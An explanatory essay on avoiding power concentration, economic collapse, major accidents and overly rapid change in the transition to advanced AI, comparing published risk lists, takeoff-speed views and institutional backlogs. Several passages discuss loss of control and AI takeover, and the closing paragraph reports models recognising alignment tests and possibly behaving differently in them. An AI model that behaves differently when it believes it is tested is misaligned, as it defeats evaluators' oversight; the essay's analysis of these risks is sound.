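# Avoiding Power Concentration, Economic Collapse, Major Accidents and Overly Rapid Change in the Transition to Advanced AI

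## The transition to advanced AI and the outcomes to avoid

The artificial intelligence (AI) transition is the period in which AI goes from assisting people to doing most of the work, research and administration they now do. It could bring large gains in medicine, science and living standards and still go badly. The four main outcomes to avoid are power concentrated in a few hands, an economic shock that ends in collapse, a major safety incident, and change faster than people and institutions can absorb.

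A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models in existence at a given time. Recursive self-improvement is AI doing the research that produces better AI, which then does further research. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans at almost every intellectual task. The mathematician I. J. Good imagined self-improvement leading to superintelligence through an "intelligence explosion". The idea, as the economics writer Noah Smith (2026) describes it in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, is that the smarter AI gets, the faster it can make itself smarter.

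"Superintelligence" is a loose term in public use. At the United Nations in September 2026, President Trump proposed it as a new name for frontier AI in general. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, objects that such labels distort how people understand and regulate the technology. Dario Amodei, who heads the frontier AI company Anthropic, uses a more exact threshold in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). His "powerful AI" is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields and can work alone on a task for days or weeks, and its owner can run millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed.

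By December 2026 AI had not reached that threshold, but it had moved much closer. METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, tracks the length of software tasks that AI completes half the time, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) reports that this length doubled roughly every seven months from 2019, and every three to four months since 2024. Amodei put it at about four hours at the start of 2026. At the faster rate it would double three or four times in a year, reaching 32 to 64 hours by the start of 2027. During 2026 AI systems also found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities in widely used software. In November a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. AI remained weak at open-ended work.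 *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) reports an experiment in which frontier systems carried out their own research projects and expert reviewers rejected every resulting paper without hesitation.

### The four outcomes

Power concentration means that a few people or organisations gain control that others can no longer check or reverse. A government that wants to turn its tax authority on political opponents today needs officials to do the work, and some of them may leak, blow the whistle or resign. In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, Boaz Barak (2026), a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, imagines AI agents doing the same job, which would do none of these things. He regards this as a danger in democracies as well as elsewhere.

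An economic shock is a fall in jobs, incomes, demand or asset values faster than the economy can adjust. Economic collapse is a shock so deep that production, public finances or basic provision fail for years. Entry-level jobs in finance, consulting and law require similar general abilities, so a graduate who can't enter one of these professions can usually try another. Amodei expects AI to disrupt all of them at once. In 2025 he predicted that it could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. That would be a severe shock, but it would become a collapse only if the lost wages reduced spending, tax revenue and debt repayment, and governments failed to contain these effects.

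A major safety incident is serious, large-scale harm from AI misuse, AI failure or loss of control. Loss of control means that AI systems act against human intentions in ways people cannot stop or correct. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995 and killed 14 people. Amodei recalls that it also tried to make anthrax and Ebola but lacked the expertise. He fears that an AI model could supply that expertise to a similar group, step by step over weeks or months. Much smaller incidents can also change politics. Sinha names two triggers for the surge of public concern about AI safety in September 2026: a security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and the public resignation of an Anthropic researcher.

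Change is too rapid when its pace exceeds absorptive capacity, which is the amount of change per unit of time that people and institutions can handle without lasting damage. Pace is the amount of technical, economic or political change per unit of time, as distinct from the total amount. For example, Amodei points out that the US government could probably record every conversation held in public without violating the Constitution. Citizens had little to fear from this while nobody could sort through so many recordings. AI can transcribe them and piece together a picture of most citizens' loyalties, and this may happen years before a legislature prohibits it.

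### Why state them as things to avoid

People disagree about what a good future looks like. Some want a world with little work, while others think work gives life structure, and views differ on how much authority to give machines. Far fewer people disagree that engineered pandemics and a dictatorship that nobody can remove should be avoided, because either would ruin almost any future they might want. People can therefore act together on a list of outcomes to avoid without first agreeing on what they want.

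There is less agreement once a list of outcomes to avoid names particular actors. Barak, writing openly as an American, counts it as a bad outcome if AI shifts world power towards authoritarian states. Amodei places the Chinese Communist Party first among those who might seize power with AI, but a reader in Beijing would draw up a different list. It helps to define power concentration by whether others can still check or reverse an actor's control, since that test applies equally to a party, a president and a company.

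Avoiding ruin also does not guarantee a good outcome. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that solving alignment, the task of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, is not enough. Many who expect superintelligence believe that aligned AI will solve the remaining problems, but some of those problems will arrive before aligned superintelligence does. Some solutions also have a deadline. For example, rivals will sign an agreement to share power only while none of them knows who will come out ahead. Amodei describes a subtler failure, in which an AI watches a person's every move and tells them what to do and say, so that their life goes well but they lack freedom.

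A society could avoid all four outcomes by refusing most of what AI offers, but it would also lose the benefits. Kapoor and colleagues cite the resistance to self-driving cars, which they regard as safer than human drivers. People who die in preventable crashes do not appear on any list of AI disasters, so anyone who uses such a list to guide decisions needs to account separately for the benefits lost.

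### Three published lists

A list of the dangers depends heavily on how its author groups them, as three examples show. Amodei asks what a national security adviser should fear if a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" appeared around 2027, and answers with five groups of risk. MacAskill and Moorhouse, who write for the research organisation Forethought, list "grand challenges", which they define as developments whose handling significantly affects the value of present and future life. Barak supposes that the transition has gone very badly within a decade or so, and sorts the possible explanations into families that may overlap.

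| Danger | Amodei | MacAskill and Moorhouse | Barak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control to AI | Own group, "autonomy risks" | Own challenge, "AI takeover" | Own family |
| Misuse and new weapons | Own group, mainly about biology | Own challenge, including weapons that states build | Own family: cyberattacks, and biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear harm |
| Seizure of power by people | Own group | Own challenge, with the permanent entrenchment of values as another | Two families: a few people at home, authoritarian states abroad |
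| Job loss and inequality | Own group, together with concentrated wealth | No heading; a shrinking share of income for labour comes under power | Inside power concentration, and again as a source of instability |
| Damage to public reasoning | Propaganda as a tool for seizing power | Own challenge | A source of instability |
| Races between companies or states | An obstacle to the remedies | Own challenge | A source of instability |
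| Treatment of digital minds; ownership of space | No group | Two challenges | No family |
| Many smaller harms combining | Discussed as tension between the dangers | Discussed as interaction between challenges | Own family, the "hot mess" |
| Pace of change | Inside economic disruption, and again in a fifth group, "indirect effects" | The condition that makes every challenge harder | The condition in which smaller harms combine |

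All three papers discuss loss of control, misuse and the seizure of power, but do not give them equal weight. Amodei rejects the argument that AI will inevitably seek power, but considers misalignment a real risk because training so often produces unplanned behaviour. Barak thinks a scheming AI is less likely than he once might have, because current models usually fail in ways related to their task, such as cutting a corner or following an instruction too literally, rather than by secretly pursuing an unrelated goal. MacAskill and Moorhouse discuss takeover only briefly because others have covered it at length, but they still think it gets too little attention.

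MacAskill and Moorhouse have the longest list because they ask a wider question. Their list includes the legal rights of digital beings and the allocation of other star systems, which could matter enormously over centuries but would not become crises in the next few years. Many of their entries describe opportunities as well as threats. Their most useful addition for someone steering the transition is probably the permanent entrenchment of values. A regime can copy the values of its AI servants unchanged from one generation to the next, which no regime has been able to do with human supporters.

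The lists differ most on the economy. Only Amodei gives job loss its own group, and even he does not expect output to fall. He suggests that it might grow by 10 to 20 per cent a year while a large part of the population loses its place in the labour market. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect factories and robots to multiply, and Barak expects growth to pay for a larger safety net. All of them worry about who receives the income. None of the three lists includes economic collapse, in the sense of failing production or public finances, so the case for fearing it must rest on other evidence.

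Barak considers a "hot mess" the most likely family of bad outcomes. He compares it with the First World War, which no party intended as a four-year global conflict. In his sketch, voters blame AI for job losses and public opinion sours. Datacentre construction slows, computing power runs short, and companies reserve what they have for their most lucrative clients. A terrorist group then uses AI in an attack that is serious but well short of catastrophic. The US government panics and bars new models from general release, so frontier models operate only inside the laboratories and the security services. China begins a secret programme. Eventually one side believes it holds a large but temporary lead and is tempted to strike first. Every event before the last is survivable, and a list that treats each danger separately would not show how one leads to the next.

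The pace of change belongs on the list twice, because it aggravates the other dangers and is also a danger in its own right. MacAskill and Moorhouse treat it as a multiplier. They estimate that research sped up by AI would compress a century of technological progress into a decade, raising consequential, hard-to-reverse decisions in quick succession. But rapid change could still harm a society that handled the other dangers well. Amodei's fifth group of risks covers what might go wrong after people have dealt with every risk in the first four, for instance if medicine gained the power to alter human intelligence before anyone understood the effects. In Barak's scenario, the harm comes from many changes arriving at once, which a slower-moving society could have handled one at a time.

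### Ranking the outcomes

Nobody can guard equally against everything, so it matters which outcomes are worse. One test is how many people the outcome harms and how badly. Another is whether anyone can undo the harm afterwards. The last is whether the outcome disables the means of correcting other harms, such as elections, courts, a free press and honest research.

A recession is a large-scale harm that can put millions of people out of work, some of whom never regain what they lost. But the economy as a whole usually recovers within a few years, and society can still correct its mistakes in the meantime, because newspapers report the unemployment figures and voters can remove the government. Barak relies on this when he argues that a permanent underclass is not tenable while democracy survives. If AI causes economic pain to most voters, he argues, the government will have to respond, though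 it will respond better if it has prepared.

A permanent seizure of power is far worse than the recession over any period longer than the first year, although the recession would have more victims in that year and hardly anyone need lose a job or a life on the day of the seizure. Amodei, like MacAskill and Moorhouse, explains why the seizure would be hard to reverse. Today's dictators depend on soldiers, police and officials, who may refuse an order or change sides. An automated army and civil service would remove that dependence, and with it the usual way in which such regimes fall. Later mistakes would also become permanent, because no court or electorate could stop the rulers if they caused a famine or deployed unsafe AI.

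It is less clear whether a country could recover from an AI-driven economic shock. Barak's reassurance assumes that voters keep their influence, and Amodei is not sure they would. He argues that democracy ultimately rests on the economy's need for the population, and that this arrangement may stop working once the economy can run without them. On that view, a country could pay generous benefits to everyone who lost work and still lose its ability to correct mistakes, if the benefits came from a small group whose wealth let it control policy. Ordinary unemployment would resemble the recession, but a lasting loss of the population's economic leverage would be closer to the seizure of power and would call for different remedies.

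Safety incidents span the whole scale. The harm from a cyberattack that closes a hospital for a week is reversible for most patients. An engineered pandemic could kill millions and still leave governments able to learn from it. Loss of control over very capable AI would fail every test, since the systems could block any attempt at repair. Rapid change causes no deaths by itself. Most of its harm falls under the third test, because correction takes time. Barak observes that legislatures and courts have adapted to AI much more slowly than the executive branch they are supposed to check.

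These tests measure only how bad an outcome would be. Informed people disagree widely about how likely these outcomes are, and the tests can't settle that.

### How fast the transition will go

Much of the disagreement about likelihood stems from disagreement about speed. Williams breaks what he calls the superintelligence perspective into a chain of claims. On this view, AI will probably automate most of the work of building better AI within a few years, which will dramatically speed up progress. This will quickly produce systems far better than the best humans at virtually every cognitive task, and those systems will transform the world very soon after they arrive, whereas electricity and the internet took decades to do so.

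Amodei holds a version of this view. In January 2026 he wrote that powerful AI could be as little as one to two years away, and that models might autonomously build their successors just as soon. By November some observers were more alarmed. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the safety researcher Paul Christiano now thinks an AI takeover is possible within six to twelve months and wants a pause, and that the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. They were reacting in part to a METR assessment, which found that Anthropic's models had improved on benchmarks at nearly twice their earlier rate since October 2025, and that AI had probably caused most of the acceleration.

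The record of past forecasts also gives this side some support. In a 2022 tournament, forecasters with proven skill gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of achieving a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI achieved one in July 2025.

The best-known alternative is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), in which the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor put AI in the same class as electricity and the internet, which changed the world and remained tools under human control. They distinguish the invention of new methods, the development of useful products, and adoption by businesses and the public, each of which has its own speed limit. Diffusion, the spread of a technology into use, usually lags behind invention, so they expected transformative effects to take decades. They called superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized" and expected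 a growing part of human work to consist of controlling AI. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they clarified that by "normal" they did not mean mundane or predictable.

Their November 2026 position, written with the policy researcher Rishi Bommasani, has a different emphasis. Kapoor and colleagues expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take recursive self-improvement seriously enough to build tests for it. They still hold that the pace of society's transformation will depend on how quickly people and organisations change. They give the example of medicine, where some enthusiasts expect superintelligence to cure nearly all diseases rapidly, and a sceptic may reply that clinical trials take years whatever AI discovers. Kapoor and colleagues accept the sceptic's point and then ask how to make trials faster. They want institutions to reform, and they criticise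 both people who defend existing arrangements for their own sake and people who assume that superintelligence will remove every obstacle.

Two questions divide the camps. One is whether automating the tasks in a field amounts to automating the field. In a September 2026 note, Narayanan argues from the experience of software companies that it does not. At many of them, AI now writes nearly all the code, yet they still need engineers and ship products only moderately faster. AI does any task that someone can specify, and people do the work in between, which is hard to formalise but still essential. He expects AI research to follow the same pattern. Amodei would reply that such gaps close quickly, because developers collect examples of what a model does badly and train the next one on them. METR's finding supports Amodei's view, while the rejected research papers support Narayanan's. Narayanan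 accepts that the present limits on AI's creativity and judgement may soon disappear.

The two sides also disagree about how long organisations can hold up a technology that is able to do their work. Amodei thinks slow adoption only postpones the effects, because new companies built around AI will displace the firms that hesitate. He still expects many of the social consequences to arrive a few years after the capability does, which is why his forecast for office jobs runs to five years and his forecast for powerful AI to one or two. The other side expects a lag of decades.

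The events of 2026 strongly support the superintelligence side's view of capabilities, especially in mathematics and code, where a computer or an expert can check the answer. They are much weaker evidence about hospitals, courts and ordinary firms. Williams, who leans towards the sceptics, concedes that their best arguments affect only the speed and scale of the change, not its direction. He finds none of them conclusive and thinks collective decisions should give real weight to the chance that the sceptics are wrong.

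An error in either direction would do harm. If superintelligence is near, a government that plans for decades of gradual adoption will write its rules on military and police AI after someone has already used it to take power. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that if AI instead behaves like earlier technologies, its main problems will be familiar ones such as inequality, and drastic measures to contain superintelligence will make matters worse. Narayanan still shares some ground with those who expect superintelligence soon. He thinks human control could break down if AI improves itself fully autonomously, with no points at which people oversee the process. He would rather regulators target that closed loop than set thresholds for computing power.

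## Measuring the pace of change against the capacity to absorb it

Between the 1490s and the 1640s, English governments tried to slow the enclosure of farmland. Landlords were hedging off open fields and village commons, and many turned ploughed land into sheep pasture, which needed far fewer workers. In *The Great Transformation* (1944), the economic historian Karl Polanyi used this episode to argue that the speed of a change can matter as much as its direction.

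Polanyi accepted that enclosure made England richer. Enclosed land was worth two or three times as much as open land, and its wool supplied a cloth industry that employed some of the people who had lost their farms. But new trades take years to grow, and an evicted family needs an income within months. He argued that whether the dispossessed found another living before they were ruined depended on how fast the change happened compared with how fast they could adjust.

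Polanyi argued that a policy can fail to stop a trend and still slow it enough for people to cope. He was answering nineteenth-century historians who had called the laws against enclosure futile because enclosure went ahead anyway. Landlords did evade the laws. Some ploughed a single furrow across a pasture to escape the penalty, and others packed juries with their own servants. Polanyi's argument is more convincing as logic than as history, since nobody can observe how fast enclosure would have gone without the laws. But the logic is enough to show why the total amount of change is a poor guide to the harm it does. Two countries can end up with the same farms and industries, but if one changes too fast for people to cope, a generation there may be reduced to begging.

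A single overall rate of change for AI would hide too much, because models can improve quickly while offices and factories barely change. Capability, diffusion and physical effects (improvements in the material world, such as better batteries or cheaper machines) advance at different speeds and need separate measures.

### How fast capability is rising

A language model first learns by predicting text, one fragment at a time. Its pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. To calculate it, researchers take the probability *p* that the model gave to each fragment that actually came next, compute −log *p*, and average the results.

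In November 2026 OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 models it had trained since GPT-3.5, measured on the same sample of its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the data for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, then by about 0.156 a year from February 2026, 7.1 times as fast. Standard scaling laws, which predict loss from the computing power and data used in training, would have suggested a slowdown.

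This doesn't mean AI is becoming useful seven times as fast. The safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. The measure also excludes reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, makes this point in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which publishes the equivalent curve for the company. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss, as Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, but their capability scores were 127 and 149.

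Mowshowitz reads the chart as showing that OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although models learned to reason in that time. On that reading, the sevenfold figure compares a fast period with one in which pretraining had stalled. *gw's Shortform*, a forum post by gw (2026), suggests that the jump came when OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems and two years of ordinary human research took effect at once. If so, the steep slope reflects catching up and will end. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve may be partly a measurement artefact, and OpenAI concedes that its test sample is small.

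Broader measures show a milder acceleration. The research group Epoch AI found that several of its capability metrics began rising faster when reasoning models arrived in 2024, but a metric based on a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools showed no acceleration. On Epoch AI's general index, the best score rose from 150 in August 2025 to almost 159 in March 2026. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a blogger's thread begun in 2024, breaks the index down by company. OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025, and each then held steady. That pattern looks more like two companies adopting the same method at different times than like progress feeding on itself. The pattern is weaker evidence about late 2026, because a feedback loop that had only just begun would hardly affect the index yet.

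The cost of a given ability is also falling quickly. GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million text fragments when OpenAI released it in late 2022. By March 2025, according to MacAskill and Moorhouse, a faster and better model cost about $0.04, and they estimate that the cost falls about tenfold each year. As costs fall, capabilities that only a few laboratories can afford become available to everyone else, including people who intend harm.

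### How fast people use it, and how fast the physical world changes

AI adoption looks slower when measured by how much work people delegate to AI than by the number of users. More than a billion people use AI, but that count gives equal weight to someone who asks for a recipe once a month and a firm that hands its accounts to an AI agent.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts of the length of task that AI completes 80 per cent of the time with internal data from OpenAI and Google. Estimates derived from benchmarks were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal figure also grew much more slowly than the extrapolations between June and October 2026. The exact ratios depend on how one converts an index score into a task length, but the conversion alone is unlikely to explain so large a gap. The gap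 fits Narayanan's point about the work that nobody can fully specify.

Anthropic reported that its staff merge eight times as much code per day as before AI. In METR's research *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that, on standard economic assumptions, this makes individual researchers somewhat more than twice as productive. An earlier METR study in the *Notes* found that project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written software changes that passed the automated tests. These findings come from AI companies and software projects, so a hospital or a building firm has probably changed less.

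In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, Cotra (2026) proposes measuring progress in the physical world in "years of progress" per calendar year. One year of progress is the average annual amount of discovery and improvement over the past 20 years in fields such as batteries, materials, robotics and spacecraft. She then asks how many years of progress each calendar year would bring if AI could do all the intellectual work in those fields from 2028.

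Some people expect AI to improve itself to vastly superhuman levels within months, while physical technology barely changes, and then to deliver centuries of progress in months or even days. On what Cotra calls the slow view, this feedback loop also needs robots that build chips, power plants and more robots. People would then see physical signs before AI had fully automated science, but the world would still become unrecognisable within years. Many sceptics expect a score only slightly above one, or think AI will only keep progress from stalling.

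So far the yardstick is most useful for exposing disagreements. Two people can agree that human-level AI is three years away and differ a hundredfold on how fast things will change afterwards. The recent average is defined as one, and the higher scores are forecasts. In August 2026 METR researchers looked for an acceleration in public records of discoveries, but only in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms, where progress doesn't require building anything physical. Similar records for batteries or industrial chemistry would reveal any speedup in physical progress much earlier than national growth figures would.

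### A century of progress in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (March 2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse predict a score of ten or more on a measure similar to this one. They calculate it by comparing growth in human research effort with growth in AI research effort.

1. Human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year, because the number of researchers rises slowly.
2. The computing power behind notable training runs grows about 4.5-fold a year. Better algorithms also cut the computing needed for a given result about threefold a year. Together these raise "effective" training compute more than tenfold a year.
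3. Efficiency gains make trained models cheaper to run. A model of fixed ability costs about a tenth as much to run after a year, and companies have about 2.5 times as much computing power to run it on. Multiplying 10 by 2.5 gives a 25-fold annual increase in the number of AI researchers of a given quality.
4. Suppose AI research effort has caught up with human effort, so that each counts as 1. A year later people contribute about 1.04 and AI contributes 25. The total has gone from 2 to 26.

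Human effort growing at 4 per cent a year would take about 65 years to achieve the same thirteenfold increase. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider 25-fold an underestimate because developers could use the gains to run smarter researchers rather than just more of them. Further improvements after pretraining could raise the figure to 75-fold.

More research effort does not bring proportionally more technological progress, because discoveries tend to get harder as the easy ones run out. As a simplified illustration, which is not the paper's own derivation, suppose the level of technology depends on all the research ever done. If effort grows 4 per cent a year for a century, the accumulated total grows about fiftyfold, so another century's worth of progress requires another fiftyfold increase. AI effort that starts level with human effort and grows 25-fold a year would supply that increase in under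 three years. At fivefold a year, it would take just under five.

The result would therefore hold even if the trends weakened considerably, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect some weakening. They estimate that training runs can grow roughly another 10,000-fold before they reach power and other limits, and that algorithms might improve a further 1,000-fold. Spread over a decade, that is about a fivefold yearly increase in effective compute, at most half the earlier rate.

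The calculation is much more sensitive to the assumption that more thinking produces more technology. If a project spends half its time on thinking and half on building and testing, even instant thinking would only double its speed. More generally, if a fraction *f* of the original time cannot shrink, the project can speed up by at most 1/*f*, so a tenfold speedup is possible only if *f* is no more than a tenth. MacAskill and Moorhouse partly accept this. They expect rapid progress in mathematics, computer science and computational biology, and much less in particle physics or drug development, where experiments are slow or expensive. AI can reduce *f* by running simulations, choosing better experiments and operating laboratories around the clock. Whether a "century in a decade" describes technology as a whole or mainly the parts that happen on computers depends on how far AI can reduce *f*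 in each field.

### What holds back the later speeds, and where it fails

Testing takes time because some facts only emerge slowly. Nobody can learn in a week whether a bridge coating survives ten winters, though a good accelerated test may give a fair idea. The clinical trials that Kapoor and colleagues discuss have the same limit. Regulation adds further delay, because if AI yields ten times as many proposed drugs and the regulator keeps the same staff, most of the extra drugs must wait for review. Organisational change is even slower. An insurer that wants to use AI to settle claims must first connect its records, retrain its staff and decide who is responsible for a wrongful refusal.

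Some of these delays will shrink under pressure. Regulators can hire more staff or use AI to read applications, and slow firms face competition from the AI-built rivals that Amodei expects. Robots could eventually do much of the building, which is why even Cotra's "slow" view ends in drastic change. But each of these remedies takes time, and there is a strong case that widespread physical effects will lag capability by years. The case for a lag of many decades is weaker, because nearly all the delays would have to persist despite the large profits to be made by removing them.

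The obstacles that slow a technology's spread also delay useful applications more than harmful ones. Gabe and Shimi (2026) argue in *The Destabilising Effect of Technology* that destructive uses of a technology are usually easier to find than constructive ones, since breaking a thing takes less energy and knowledge than building it. Nuclear weapons preceded civilian nuclear electricity by a decade. Within days of the publication of a new virus's genome, scientists can design a vaccine or a more dangerous version of the virus. The vaccine then needs trials, factories and willing patients, whereas someone releasing the virus would need none of these. A long average lag in diffusion may therefore give little protection against the most dangerous uses.

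### What limits absorption

Gabe and Shimi describe a new technology as a shock that lasts until people know how to handle its harmful uses. Laws, treaties and social norms absorb the shock. Gabe and Shimi credit such institutions for the absence of nuclear attacks in war since 1945, though some luck was involved, since close calls have occurred about once a decade or more often. They think societies now absorb shocks less well, partly because technology moves faster and partly because institutions have become weaker and more rigid. These two causes call for different policies, because slowing technology would not repair a legislature that no longer passes laws. They also expect AI development on its present course to end in human extinction by default, but establishing that would take much more than this model.

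How quickly a society can absorb change depends largely on legislation, court rulings and retraining. Legislatures work to fixed calendars, and a bill needs time for hearings, drafting and votes even when everyone agrees on it. Courts then need cases before they can settle what the law means. Retraining depends on how fast people learn, and it is only worthwhile if the new skill stays valuable for longer than the course lasts. A two-year course wastes a displaced worker's time if AI will be doing the new job within eighteen months.

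Defences lag because somebody has to install them. AI can find a software flaw and write the repair within hours, but a hospital may have to wait for a safe moment to shut down the affected machine. Learning from mistakes is hardest to speed up, because the harm has to become apparent, investigators have to find the cause, and people have to change what they do. If a new model replaces the old one before then, the lesson may no longer apply.

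MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the twentieth century replayed at ten times its speed. The Cuban Missile Crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if those involved had been forced to decide within 24 hours, they would have chosen a different and much riskier course. Human thought and official timetables would not speed up along with technology, so MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that a closer comparison is a century with the same technological change in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

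### A worked example of a backlog

The same amount of change can be manageable or not, depending on how fast it arrives. Suppose, using invented numbers, that AI creates 150 problems that need an institutional response, such as a new kind of fraud or a gap in liability law, and that institutions can resolve 30 a year. If 30 problems arrive in each of five years, institutions resolve them all. If the same 150 arrive over four years, doubling each year from 10 to 80, 60 are still unresolved at the end of the fourth year.

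| Year | New problems | Problems cleared | Backlog at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 40 | 30 | 10 |
| 4 | 80 | 30 | 60 |

Each year's backlog is the previous year's backlog plus new problems, minus the 30 that institutions can solve in a year, with a minimum of zero. Of the 60 problems left unsolved, 30 would remain even if problems had arrived at a steady rate, because institutions can solve only 120 in four years. The other 30 remain because few problems appeared in the first two years, which left some capacity unused. An observer in those years would have seen every problem solved promptly and concluded that the system was coping well.

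The idle capacity is a reason to prepare early, because officials who used it on problems they could foresee would halve the final backlog. Without that preparation, the backlog of 60 would take two more years to clear even if arrivals stopped after the fourth year. If arrivals instead doubled again to 160, it would reach 190 by the end of the fifth.

AI can raise the clearing rate as well as the number of problems. Suppose it lets institutions clear 50% more problems each year than the year before, so that their capacity rises from 30 to 45, then to about 68 and 101. If arrivals keep doubling, no backlog appears in the first four years, but about 8 problems are left over at the end of the fifth and about 100 by the end of the sixth. Faster clearing delays the backlog by two years, which could be very valuable, and a clearing rate that doubled along with arrivals would prevent it altogether.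 MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI advisers to help significantly but think that human brains and institutional schedules will still limit good decisions.

The model also counts a pandemic weapon and a badly worded consumer rule as one problem each, although failing to stop the weapon could matter more than all the other problems combined. It ignores interactions between problems and assumes that unresolved problems do not get worse. It assumes that the quality of responses stays constant, but a hurried institution may clear one problem with a rule that creates new ones. Overload can also lower the clearing rate if staff have to spend their time answering complaints about delays.

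### Two institutions that ran short of capacity

Scientific publishing met this problem early, because AI can write papers but people still have to judge them. arXiv is a free online archive where researchers post papers, usually before peer review, and volunteer moderators check the submissions. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Monthly submissions took eight years to double, then nearly doubled again in two. The September 2026 papers also generated almost 9,000 support tickets. Avasthi (2026), a critic of arXiv's response, reports that submissions in the artificial intelligence category grew more than sixfold in two years.

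From 1 October 2026, arXiv allowed each submitter two papers a month and three active submissions at a time, with rejected papers counting towards the total. Boboris explains that there used to be a practical limit to how fast anyone could write papers. The cap restores such a limit while arXiv improves its tools and decides what the new norm should be. The science blogger telescoper (2026) quickly pointed out that the cap applies to the person who submits a paper, not to all its authors, so a large group can get around it by taking turns to submit.

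Avasthi objects that volunteer moderators' time now determines how much science enters the record. A researcher whose AI agents run analyses overnight may have more than two good papers a month, and the cap treats these the same as worthless ones. This is a real drawback of protecting a slow institution by slowing everything that passes through it. But arXiv could hardly have continued as before, and delaying a paper by a month usually does little harm. *How can research platforms deal with the 'slop' deluge?* (Jones, 2026) describes a wider debate about how to protect the scientific literature while AI multiplies low-quality work.

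The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 submissions in each of 2025 and 2026. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* gives the organisers' reasons for changing the rules for 2027: AI had made it much easier to solve important open problems without understanding them, and submissions to neighbouring conferences were already growing by 50 to 66 per cent in a year. Submissions to ICLR, a large machine learning conference, had risen from 20,000 to 60,000. The organisers expected STOC to receive 1,200 to 1,600 submissions, or many more without new rules. With the rules in place, STOC's public list showed 1,665 submissions.

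Each author may put their name on at most five papers. Submissions are public and carry the authors' names. The STOC call for papers lets both authors and reviewers use AI under certain conditions. Authors must record a 20- to 30-minute talk. Under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, a human author must present it, and reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk alone.

The talk is the most interesting of these measures. Writing a proof used to take months of work, which discouraged careless submissions and gave some assurance that the author understood the result. AI removed the need for that work. The talk takes less work, but a person still has to do it. The reviewing workload remains severe, because even with only one reviewer per paper, 1,665 papers come to about 17 for each of the 99 members of the programme committee. In the terms of the toy example, arXiv has mainly tried to slow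 arrivals, while STOC is also trying to clear them faster with AI.

Both organisations have advantages that a court or a ministry lacks. They can change their rules within months, they control who may submit, and their wrong decisions rarely ruin anyone. A benefits office that receives twice as many appeals can't tell claimants to appeal only twice a year. If fast, specialised institutions run by unusually technical people struggle when submissions double in one or two years, slower ones with legal duties to the public will probably struggle more.

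### Warning signs

Comparing the rate of change with the rate of response is more informative than looking at absolute levels. Most of the comparisons below require only records that institutions already keep.

| What to record | Reading that should cause concern |
|---|---|
| New cases and completed cases each quarter, for courts, regulators and safety bodies | Arrivals exceed completions for a year or more |
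| Age of the oldest and the typical unresolved case | Age rises even though staff and AI tools have increased |
| Time for incoming work to double, and time to change the rules that govern it | Work doubles before a rule change can take effect |
| Caps, closures and waived checks | Bodies with duties to the public start to ration access or skip review |
| Time from discovery of a flaw to its repair in most affected systems | Attackers exploit flaws faster than owners repair them |
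| "Years of progress" in several physical technologies | The score rises well above one in weapons or biology before defences improve |
| Share of AI development that AI does, and the quality of human monitoring | The share rises while monitoring stays the same or gets worse |

Lorica plans to watch the last two in 2027 and thinks they deserve at least as much attention as model performance. Employment figures also belong on such a list, because Polanyi's central question was whether displaced people found other work in time.

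Another sign is that AI progress is becoming harder to measure. In November 2026 METR published an assessment by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The same month, a study in METR's *Notes* found that recent models can increasingly tell tests of their alignment from tests of their ability, often because the setting looks fake. A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it, which would make it harder for evaluators to track the pace of change.

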